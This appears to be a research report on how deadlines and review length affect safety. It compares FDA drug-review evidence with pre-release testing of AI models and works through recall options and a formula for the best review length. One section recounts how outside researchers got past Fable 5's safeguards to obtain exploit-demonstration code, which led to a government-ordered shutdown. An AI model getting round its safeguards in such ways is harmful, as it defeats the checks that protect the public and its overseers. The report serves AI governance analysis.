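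Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, chemically or in how they acted on the body, which is evidence against the idea that agencies save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Differences in market size and priority status didn't explain the American result either.

Companies might also time their applications to get a hurried review. A company that wanted a December decision would apply in February for a standard drug or in June for a priority drug. Cohen and colleagues used application dates to identify drugs whose deadlines should have fallen in December and found no more adverse effects among them than among other drugs.

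That check weakens the idea that companies cause the problem, but it doesn't strengthen the case that rushing was to blame. Drugs due in December are presumably more likely than others to get a December decision, so if hurried decisions cause harm, at least some extra harm should appear in this group. The effect may have been too diluted to detect, since many December approvals are of drugs with other due dates.

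#### The possible cost in lives

Cohen and colleagues estimated how many deaths the December rush might cause in the US and EU. About 77 drugs are approved there each December, and a drug approved in another month has about 1,200 reports of adverse effects on average. Their calculation was

77 × 1,200 × 20% ≈ 18,500 extra reports a year

In the US, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which would imply about 1,400 extra deaths. Other assumptions gave figures as high as 9,000.

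These numbers hold only if every extra report reflects harm caused by rushing. Doctors, companies and patients report suspected effects, which the drug may not have caused, and many real effects go unreported. Cohen and colleagues also note that they could not measure the drugs' benefits. If an agency is normally too cautious, a looser review might help patients overall.

They suggest capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. By their figures, this would do little in the US, where December approvals are about 1.95 times the average of the other months, but more in the rest of their sample, where they are about 2.9 times the average. They also suggest holding year-end approvals for a second review in January, which would target the hurried decisions directly but delay every drug in the group.

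These findings make it less likely that reviewers hurry only because of a financial penalty. Without a legal deadline, they might still rush to finish before certain dates, such as holidays. Spreading out the due dates could help more than removing them, especially if it kept several difficult decisions from falling just before the same holiday.

### Bunched decisions and short reviews

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found no link between the length of a drug's review and later safety problems. Their result about deadlines therefore does not support the common argument that shorter reviews are more dangerous.

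Suppose two agencies each review six drugs a year. The first spends ten months on each drug, but all six decisions come due in the last week of December, so its staff have about a day to finish each label. The second spends four months on each drug and spaces the decisions two months apart, so its staff have a week for each label. The first agency has the problem Carpenter describes, even though its reviews are much longer.

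Downing and colleagues found that near-deadline approvals had more safety events, but that drugs in the same set whose reviews took less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as other drugs. Reviewers can finish quickly when the evidence is clear, and a drug with clear evidence of safety is probably less likely to cause safety problems later, so the finding doesn't show that cutting every review to 200 days would halve the harm.

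*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) found that, among drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, those reviewed faster had more serious adverse reactions. Olson controlled for how widely doctors used each drug, how novel it was, and the age and condition of its patients. Once she also controlled for review speed, user fees had little association with adverse reactions. This is better evidence about short reviews than any of the deadline studies, but urgency could still affect both speed and risk in ways her data did not capture.

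Schick, Miller and colleagues found that priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as standard drugs to receive a new black-box warning. Priority drugs' shorter reviews may not be the only reason, because these drugs also tend to offer something new to patients with few alternatives. A doctor may accept a serious side effect from a new cancer drug that would be unacceptable in a hay fever tablet.

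Comparing drugs from before and after PDUFA avoids having to explain why one drug was reviewed faster than another. PNHP, an American doctors' group, describes a study led by the physician Cassie Frank that took this approach. Of the drugs approved before PDUFA, 21.2% later received black-box warnings or were withdrawn for safety reasons, and the share was higher among drugs approved afterward. But other things also changed, including the kinds of drugs companies developed and possibly the FDA's readiness to issue warnings.

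Claims about review length can also be repeated without these qualifications. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* warns that earlier research on new drugs linked shorter reviews to more safety actions. Its own data cover how long the FDA took to approve 146 new uses for existing drugs (a median of six months), not what happened to patients afterwards.

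The best test would compare similar drugs whose reviews differed in length for reasons unrelated to their safety. A change in 1997 comes fairly close, since Congress cut the review goal for all standard drugs from 12 months to 10. But this also moved the deadline, so researchers would have to separate the effect of two fewer months from the effect of rushing to finish.

### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

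#### Who makes the decision

The FDA decides whether a company can sell a drug, while AI developers normally make their own release decisions. A tester who runs out of time therefore can't hold back a model as an FDA reviewer can hold back a drug. The tester will probably deliver a report with fewer tests and more caveats, which the developer might not take seriously.

The drug evidence would fit better if Congress required government approval, as the MONITOR Act would. Officials could then hurry to approve a model on the last day, and they might also rush the conditions of release, which could include the safeguards the developer must keep in place and which users may have access. As with a mistake on a drug label, the decision to release might be sound but the restrictions too weak.

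AI reviewers might also have different incentives from drug reviewers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that drug agencies favour approval under pressure partly because the public counts approvals as output, while nobody can see the harm that a refusal prevents. An AI agency known mainly for finding dangerous capabilities might instead report a weak result as alarming. There is not yet enough experience with binding AI reviews to know which pressure would be stronger.

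#### What a missed date costs

The FDA can miss a few deadlines without risking PDUFA's financial penalty, which applies to the agency as a whole. The pressure to finish on time is still strong, and in fiscal 2025 the FDA was meeting its goals for 100% of applications for drugs with new active ingredients.

Before the 2008 study came out, the agency had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary, according to Fierce Pharma. Safety comparisons from the 1990s may therefore reflect stricter deadlines than reviewers face now. An AI law that copied today's drug rules would not necessarily recreate the pressure reviewers faced in the 1990s.

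The published US order on AI includes no financial penalty for running late. But if release goes ahead automatically when time runs out, a late reviewer loses any chance to influence it. That could create more pressure than PDUFA does, since a late FDA reviewer still controls the final decision. The EU Code's guaranteed minimum creates much less of this pressure.

Outside testers may also feel pressure to finish on time, even if no law penalizes delays. Developers choose most of them voluntarily, so a tester who regularly asks for another week may worry about losing access to the next model.

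#### How harm comes to light

Drug researchers can count black-box warnings, withdrawals and reported reactions, which lets them compare hundreds of products on the same measures. These measures are imperfect, and *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* notes that withdrawals are rare and can depend on more than a drug's safety. AI has no equally established record for comparing the harm from different models.

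Drug problems can also take years to appear. Downing and colleagues found a median of 4.2 years between approval and the first safety event. In the study PNHP describes, half of all black-box warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. Leading AI developers now replace their models within weeks, so a model may be out of use before anyone could observe its problems over a comparable period.

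More legal authority does not necessarily shorten this delay. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require studies of drugs already on the market and to change their labels. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports on a study of 560 drugs in which the overall time to a first safety action did not change significantly, although some actions came earlier.

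AI researchers have the advantage that they can measure the elicitation gap by testing a released model again, without waiting for anyone to suffer harm. A larger gap after rushed reviews would be evidence that testers had missed more. It would not show how much harm followed, because an ability may be hard to misuse, or the developer's safeguards may stop most people from using it.

#### Whether releases bunch at the end

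A single model's release at the end of the review window means very little, because the US order counts its 30 days back from the planned release. If the review uses the full period and the plan holds, the release will always come at the end. But drug approval decisions can fall before, at or after the deadline, which allowed Carpenter to compare them.

Bunching of releases across developers would be more informative. METR tested both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month. Two releases don't establish a pattern, but they show that the same testers can face launches close together.

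Some overlap would happen even if developers ignored one another. Suppose five developers each release a model every seven weeks, on unrelated schedules. The chance that at least two release one in the same week is

1 − (6/7)⁵ − 5 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁴ ≈ 15%

An agency could expect about eight such weeks a year. If there were many more, developers might be timing launches to compete with one another or to reach the market before a holiday. The agency would then need extra staff for those weeks or a way to spread the reviews out.

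### The AI data researchers would need

A useful record would include the date testers received each checkpoint and the planned and actual release dates. It would also show how many people worked on the review, how many other models they were testing, when they finished each test and which tests they dropped. Researchers would need to know whether an extension was possible, and what would have happened without one, to tell a rushed review from a short one. They would also need the results of later tests on the same weights, and a separate record of serious incidents and changes to safeguards.

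An observational study would take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 15% versus 5%, researchers would need about 140 models reviewed in a rush and 140 reviewed without one. Five developers each releasing a model every 49 days would produce about 37 models a year, so collecting 280 would take seven and a half years, and by then the first models would be badly out of date.

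An experiment could be faster. For each new model, three similar teams could work separately:

- One team would have five working days and no other model to test.
- Another would have 20 working days and no other model to test.
- The third would also have 20 working days, but would have two other models due on the same date.

Comparing the first two teams would show what extra time adds, and comparing the last two would show how much a pile-up of work reduces what testers find. Randomly assigning teams to conditions for each model would keep the best testers from always getting the easiest conditions.

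Researchers would compare each team's score with the best result anyone got from the same weights six months later. If the difference between two teams' scores typically varies by about 10 percentage points from model to model, researchers would need roughly 32 models to detect an average difference of 5 points. That would take about ten months of releases at the pace above, plus the six months of follow-up. The developers would have to give all three teams the same checkpoint and tools, and no team could see another's results before finishing its own.

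## Whether a mistaken release can be corrected

Any review can miss something, so the safety of a short one depends partly on what the developer can do after release. A short review followed by close monitoring may be enough if the developer can notice a dangerous ability within weeks and cut off access within hours. A developer that can't withdraw the model is relying on the review to have missed nothing important.

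A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

expected harm = q × h × (days until someone notices + days until access ends)

Suppose a review has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and the developer of a hosted model takes 30 days to notice the problem and one day to cut access. People can then misuse the model for 31 days. If it were an open-weight model, they might go on misusing it for two years, or 730 days. Assuming the harm per day is the same in both cases, the review of the open-weight model would have to reduce the chance of a miss to about 0.2% to keep the expected harm equal.

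The formula probably overstates the value of recall, because it assumes that harm builds up evenly over time. Fraudsters who send thousands of messages a day need continuing access to a model, but someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon may need access for only an afternoon. Withdrawing the model on day 31 would not get those instructions back.

### A hosted model open to everyone

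The developer of a hosted model can restrict it without switching it off. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list blocking particular users, limiting how much the model can produce in an hour, filtering its outputs and prohibiting certain uses. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit, which makes it practical to use software that runs the model as an agent. People then use such agents for cyberattacks and to destabilise a small country. The company learns of this from journalists and restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services.

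In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to go much further. The company had just released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. The timeline draws on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

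| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the treasury secretary that his researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, about 5:20 p.m. | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access |
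| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic shut off access less than five hours after the order arrived. Amazon had found the problem about two days after launch. In the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. They had not found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and the technique Amazon found was much narrower than that.

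#### The stated grounds

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He relied on legal powers over new technologies essential to national security and over exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, both described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone.

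Officials gave other reasons in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks said that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The government also reportedly feared Chinese access to Mythos. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the evidence for this was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised the issue with the company. Herrera and Nolan write that the NSA reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable's release. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted a step that some officials already favoured.

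#### Whether new test results played a part

Amazon's report was new evidence about Fable's safeguards, but it did not show that the model had a new ability. The researchers prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. Officials already knew that the underlying model was good at hacking, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos for that reason.

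The government appears not to have published any test on which it based the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI made such assessments for the department. He also said that this type of order didn't need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This exemption helps explain how the government could act within a day, but it also meant fewer people had to check whether the danger was real.

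Test results mattered when the government lifted the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. According to the Miami Herald, CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls ended.

#### What the recall cost

Fable, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable for 19 days. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took a useful tool away from people who repair software. Allied countries lost the same help. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models. When Fable returned, it was slightly less useful because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

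The government may also find it harder to force another recall this way. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. If a court agreed, officials would need a different law or the developer's cooperation.

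Cutting off access did not remove what users had already saved. Anyone who had used Fable to find a software flaw between 9 and 12 June still knew about it on 13 June. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which might help it trace such users. But if it deletes the data after 30 days and learns of a jailbreak on day 90, about two-thirds of the record will be gone.

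The June case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but much weaker evidence that withdrawal prevents harm, because Anthropic's tests suggest attackers could have got the same help elsewhere.

### A hosted model limited to selected users

A developer that limits a model to selected users knows whom to contact when something goes wrong and can cut off one user without affecting the rest. Herrera and Nolan describe such a case from Project Glasswing. The US government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic says it did so quickly.

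A limited release can still grow large. Glasswing began with 12 partners and added about 40 software companies. Officials later approved a list of 111 more organisations from Anthropic, which then reportedly told them it had added about 50 others. If none of these overlap, more than 200 organisations were due to have access, some with thousands of employees. An attacker who stole one employee's login might be able to use the model for a while before anyone noticed.

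Selected users are more likely than the public to report a problem, since they work with the developer and want to keep their access. But they may notice only problems that come up in their own work. A bank that uses Mythos to find flaws in its payment system is unlikely to discover that the model can help someone make a toxin.

The June order also cut off these partners, even though Anthropic knew who they were. Lutnick restored access for some of them two weeks later, after his department had weighed what he called "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach someone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his second letter, which included a list of approved organisations. If the first letter had included such a list, the partners might never have lost access.

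### An open-weight model

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. Microsoft noticed its mistake faster than Amazon found the problem with Fable, but several people had already downloaded the model and posted copies elsewhere. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concludes that nobody could ever remove the model from the internet.

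The developer of an open-weight model would usually also take longer to notice a problem. It has no record of what people ask the model on their own computers, so it depends on outside researchers, victims or the police to tell it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such training, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fewer than 100 training examples can undo the current ones. A developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model would have no reason to switch to it.

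Reviewers of open-weight models therefore have to allow in advance for whatever users may later add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for a different safety margin for these models because few corrections are possible after release, and notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, each tied to testable safety criteria, and would withhold a model that could not be released safely.

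Another approach is to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the danger from existing models and tools. This keeps regulators from blocking a model that makes little difference. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%.

A developer could also offer a model as a hosted service for six months before publishing the weights. Users would have time to find new abilities while the developer could still restrict access. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, but the hosted period would probably uncover more than several extra weeks of private testing.

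Open-weight models also limit how long recalling a hosted model can help. They trailed the best closed models by less than a year in late 2025, and the gap was shrinking. Recalling a hosted model might therefore give defenders only months to prepare before anyone can download a similar one.

### Why rare harms appear only with wide use

Some harms are so rare that a review of any practical size would probably miss them. Suppose n patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect. The highest rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

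(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of n people tested has a side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is accurate once n is above about 30. If none of the 1,500 or so people who take a long-term drug before its approval suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, which would mean 20,000 cases among ten million later users. A company would need to test the drug on 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

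The same arithmetic applies to the search for jailbreaks. If testers spend 3,000 hours attacking a model and find no universal jailbreak, the rate could still be one discovery per 1,000 hours. Users who then spent a million hours trying could find such a jailbreak up to 1,000 times. The true number would probably be much lower, because professional testers are better at this than most users and many of the discoveries would be the same technique. But even one discovery is serious if the person who finds the jailbreak publishes it.

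The rule works only if later users resemble the people in the test. Drug trials often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, so they may miss side effects common in those groups. Glasswing's partners were companies trying to protect their own software. A year without misuse among them would be almost no evidence of how criminals would use the same model.

This limits what a developer can learn from staged release, in which it offers a model to a small group first and widens access in steps. If 100 users cause no accidental harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, but with 10,000 users that limit falls to 0.03%. Widening access also gives more people a chance to find new abilities while the developer can still change course. But the rate of deliberate misuse stays largely unknown until unvetted people can use the model.

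### Who retests released models

Developers recognise that a single round of testing isn't enough. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 safety policy treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may" continue after release, through monitoring and investigations of serious incidents, but this wording doesn't bind the company to a date.

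Anthropic has the clearest schedule. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all its publicly deployed models. A report could still rely on old test results, so this commitment is weaker than the company's earlier six-month rule.

Other companies promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 0% on how often it requires tests. The policy set no interval between tests and stated only that the company "may choose to reevaluate certain models" when it revised the policy.

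When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos in June, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic agreed to tell the US government about malicious activity, report significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing and watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

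The law mostly covers monitoring and incidents. The EU Code of Practice requires monitoring after release, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers apply such practices inconsistently. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a researcher merely showed that a released model could do something new and dangerous, the developer would not necessarily have to report it.

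Most of these triggers depend on misuse, a jailbreak or an accident, so they could miss capabilities that grow more slowly as scaffolds improve and token prices fall, even though the weights stay the same. A rule could catch this growth by requiring a retest every six months, or sooner if token prices fell tenfold or a new scaffold raised similar models' scores by, say, 10 points. A bad result could lead to new restrictions on a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it could only be used to warn defenders.

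### Studies after a drug's approval

Drug regulators can make companies keep studying a product after it goes on sale, and sometimes approve it only on that condition. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour. The company then has to run another trial to confirm that patients benefit.

Companies often finish these trials late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials. In 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date, and four were more than five years late. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A follow-up trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

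Downing and colleagues found that safety problems can take just as long to emerge. An AI retest could be much faster than a drug trial, since it needs no patients. But a developer would have the same reason to delay it, because a new test of a product already on sale can easily produce unfavorable results and rarely brings in more customers.

In December 2022 Congress tried to deal with delays in confirmatory trials by letting the FDA require that a trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to save the checkpoint it plans to release, hire an independent tester and set the retest dates before the model goes on sale.

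## What delay costs and how to calculate a length

Faster drug reviews probably saved American patients more years of life than they took away, although the main estimate leaves out some of the harm. Nobody has published a similar estimate for AI. A simple formula can still show how the best review length depends on how quickly testers find dangerous capabilities, how much harm they prevent and how much is lost with each day of waiting. In the worked example below, the best length ranges from no review to about ten weeks.

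### What patients gained from faster reviews

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawal times to estimate what PDUFA was worth. They found that drug makers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion. The combined gains were equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life.

They compared this gain with the harm from drugs submitted in PDUFA's first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They blamed PDUFA for every withdrawal and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even with these assumptions, the loss was about 56,000 life-years, and the gain was between 2.5 and 5.5 times as large. The margin is narrower in dollars. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) puts the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the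 greatest possible safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. With the least favourable figure from each range, the gain exceeds the cost by only $1.4 billion.

Philipson and colleagues call 56,000 life-years an "extreme upper bound", but it covers only drugs that left the market, and drugs that stayed on sale with hurried labels could also have hurt people. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm from withdrawn drugs could be much larger too. In their data, each safety withdrawal was associated with 29,741 more reports of adverse events involving a death. If every report reflected a death that the drug caused, and each person lost just one year of life, two withdrawals would account for more than 56,000 lost life-years.

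That is very unlikely, because such reports record suspicions, and Carpenter and colleagues call the figures only suggestive. The number is also about 25 times the average number of reports of all kinds per drug in the data that Cohen, Gurun and Li used. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm. The economists' estimates don't settle that question either, since they measure the effect of PDUFA as a whole, including the extra staff its fees paid for.

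Some estimates of the harm from waiting are much higher. For each of 27 trials of cancer treatments that lengthened survival, *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* multiplied the gain in median survival by the number of patients who die of that cancer each year. Bringing a drug to patients one year sooner would have saved a median of 79,920 life-years worldwide, or about 219 for each day sooner. But the calculation covers the whole path from discovery to approval, and the FDA's review is a small part of that. It also includes only drugs that worked, and a reviewer doesn't know in advance which drugs will work.

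Patients also wait after a drug is approved. *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs* (Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues, 2020) found that 12 cancer drugs were approved in Europe an average of 242 days later than in the US, and that the further wait before patients could get them varied widely between countries.

The right amount of caution also depends on what people lose by waiting. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that the usual statistical standard, which allows a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug, is far too strict for pancreatic cancer. Weighing that mistake against the mistake of rejecting a useful drug would raise the allowed chance to between 24% and 28%, because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. Patients who already have a good treatment lose much less from a delay. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that more than half of the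 new drugs approved between 1980 and 2022 went through programmes that did not require them to improve on existing treatments.

### What a delay to an AI model could cost

#### Users and defenders

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If so, delaying all AI progress by a month would be extremely harmful. A 30-day review of one model does much less harm, because most people waiting for it have a good substitute in the previous model or a competitor's. Suppose the old model saves a programmer 50 minutes a day and the new one would save 60. The programmer would lose ten minutes a day during the review, or five hours in total.

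A delay could do more damage if it kept a model from people who repair software while attackers had something just as good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long each side would need to find a substitute for a withheld model, for example by stealing one or using a foreign release. Withholding gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the paper's baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. At those rates, 7.5% of such attackers and 5.6% of defenders would have a substitute after 30 days, rising to 21% and 16% after 90 days. The advantage is small over any review length that governments have considered. However, the rates are assumptions, and a rival's release could give everyone a substitute immediately.

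Defenders do best if they get a new model before attackers do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a release as a game with one turn a week. The attacker has to find a software flaw and build a way to exploit it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. If both sides get the new model at once, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. The attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first lowers it to 0.27, and the best head start is 24 weeks, or 168 days.

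That number depends on some uncertain inputs. Five copies of GPT-5.1, playing security experts, estimated how often each side would succeed at each step. The cost of delay can't be observed, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one at which the decision was not obvious. A higher cost would shorten the head start. Having only one flaw to fix instead of two would cut it to 12 weeks.

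In the game, defenders also gain nothing from a review in which only testers have the model. They gain when they can use it themselves, as Mozilla did when it fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview before the model had any public release. Even then, a head start can be too short. Suppose defenders take 63 days on average to put protection in place, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. If both times vary randomly around those averages, a 30-day head start gives a defender a 37% chance of finishing before attackers have either a substitute or the public model. A 168-day head start raises that chance to 82%.

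#### Competitors

Developers also worry about losing ground to one another and to China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A review of a finished model mainly costs the developer sales. It need not use up much of that lead, because the developer can keep using the model internally and training the next one during the review.

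Delaying training affects the lead more directly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei revealed such a delay at Anthropic on 30 November 2026. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

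The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to change much less than that suggests. In the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most progress does too. Both views could be right, since a company might lose six weeks of sales on its next model while its research hardly slowed.

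Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a much stronger model to improve their future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day rule to every model from now on would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a 60-to-90-day rule, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The 14-day wait would therefore slow progress more than the six-week training delay, because it would stop each new model from speeding up research on the next.

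The table compares these periods with the review windows. The third column uses the 49-day median gap between a leading lab's releases in 2026, as cited by R&D World. The last column shows how much of a six-month lead each period would use up if all development stopped, though a release review does not require that.

| Period | Days | Share of the gap between releases | Share of a six-month lead |
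|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 | 29% | 8% |
| EU minimum review | Up to 28 | 57% | 15% |
| US maximum review | 30 | 61% | 16% |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 42 | 86% | 23% |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60–90 | 122–184% | 33–49% |
| Landolt and colleagues' head start | 168 | 343% | 92% |

People also disagree about whether slower progress is harmful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports slowing down but rejects a pause, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and so would see an industry-wide delay as a benefit.

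The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early to learn about safety with pausing to learn in the same way later, when models are stronger. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and lessons learned now may lose value as models change, but waiting leaves the earlier models unprotected. If research is equally productive throughout and its lessons keep their value, the early pause is better. Anthropic's six weeks come before training, so their value depends partly on how well the lessons carry over to a model that has not been trained yet.

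### A formula for the best length

Let T be the length of the review in days. Four other quantities matter:

- h is the daily rate at which testers find a dangerous capability if the model has one. When h is small, it is roughly the chance of finding the capability on any given day.
- q is the chance that the model has such a capability.
- H is the harm avoided by finding it before release.
- C is the cost of one day's delay.

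Using the same discovery curve as the earlier calculation with ten testers, the chance of finding a capability that is present within T days is 1 − e^(−hT). The net benefit of the review is

qH(1 − e^(−hT)) − CT

The first part grows more and more slowly, because the longer testers search, the more likely they are to have found the capability already. The second part grows by C every day. One more day of review adds hqHe^(−hT), so the review should stop when that equals C:

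hqHe^(−hT) = C

T = (1/h) ln(hqH/C)

If hqH is below C, even the first day costs more than it is worth. Every later day is worth less, so the best length is zero.

Software engineers have used this rule for decades. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes Goel and Okumoto's version, in which q is the expected number of faults and H is the extra cost of fixing one after release. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) credits Dalal and Mallows with a similar trade-off in 1988. Goel and Okumoto also limit testing to the product's useful life. If a successor replaces an AI model after 49 days, a 69-day review of that model amounts to a decision not to release it.

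#### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and finding it before release would avoid as much harm as 4,000 days of delay would cause. Then qH/C is 5% of 4,000, or 200 days. This is the longest delay worth accepting for a test certain to find the capability. The table shows the best review length at different rates of discovery, and its last column gives the net benefit in days of delay.

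| Daily discovery rate (h) | Best length | Chance of finding the capability if present | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 days | 98% | 177 |
| 0.05 | 46 days | 90% | 134 |
| 0.02 | 69 days | 75% | 81 |
| 0.01 | 69 days | 50% | 31 |
| 0.005 | 0 days | 0% | 0 |

As discovery gets slower, the best review length first rises and then falls. Slower testers are more likely to have missed the capability so far, which gives them more reason to continue, but each day of testing is also less productive. The first day's benefit is worth about ten days of delay when h = 0.05, two when h = 0.01, and one when h = 0.005. At h = 0.005, the first day is only just worthwhile, and the benefit of a second day would be worth slightly less than the delay it caused.

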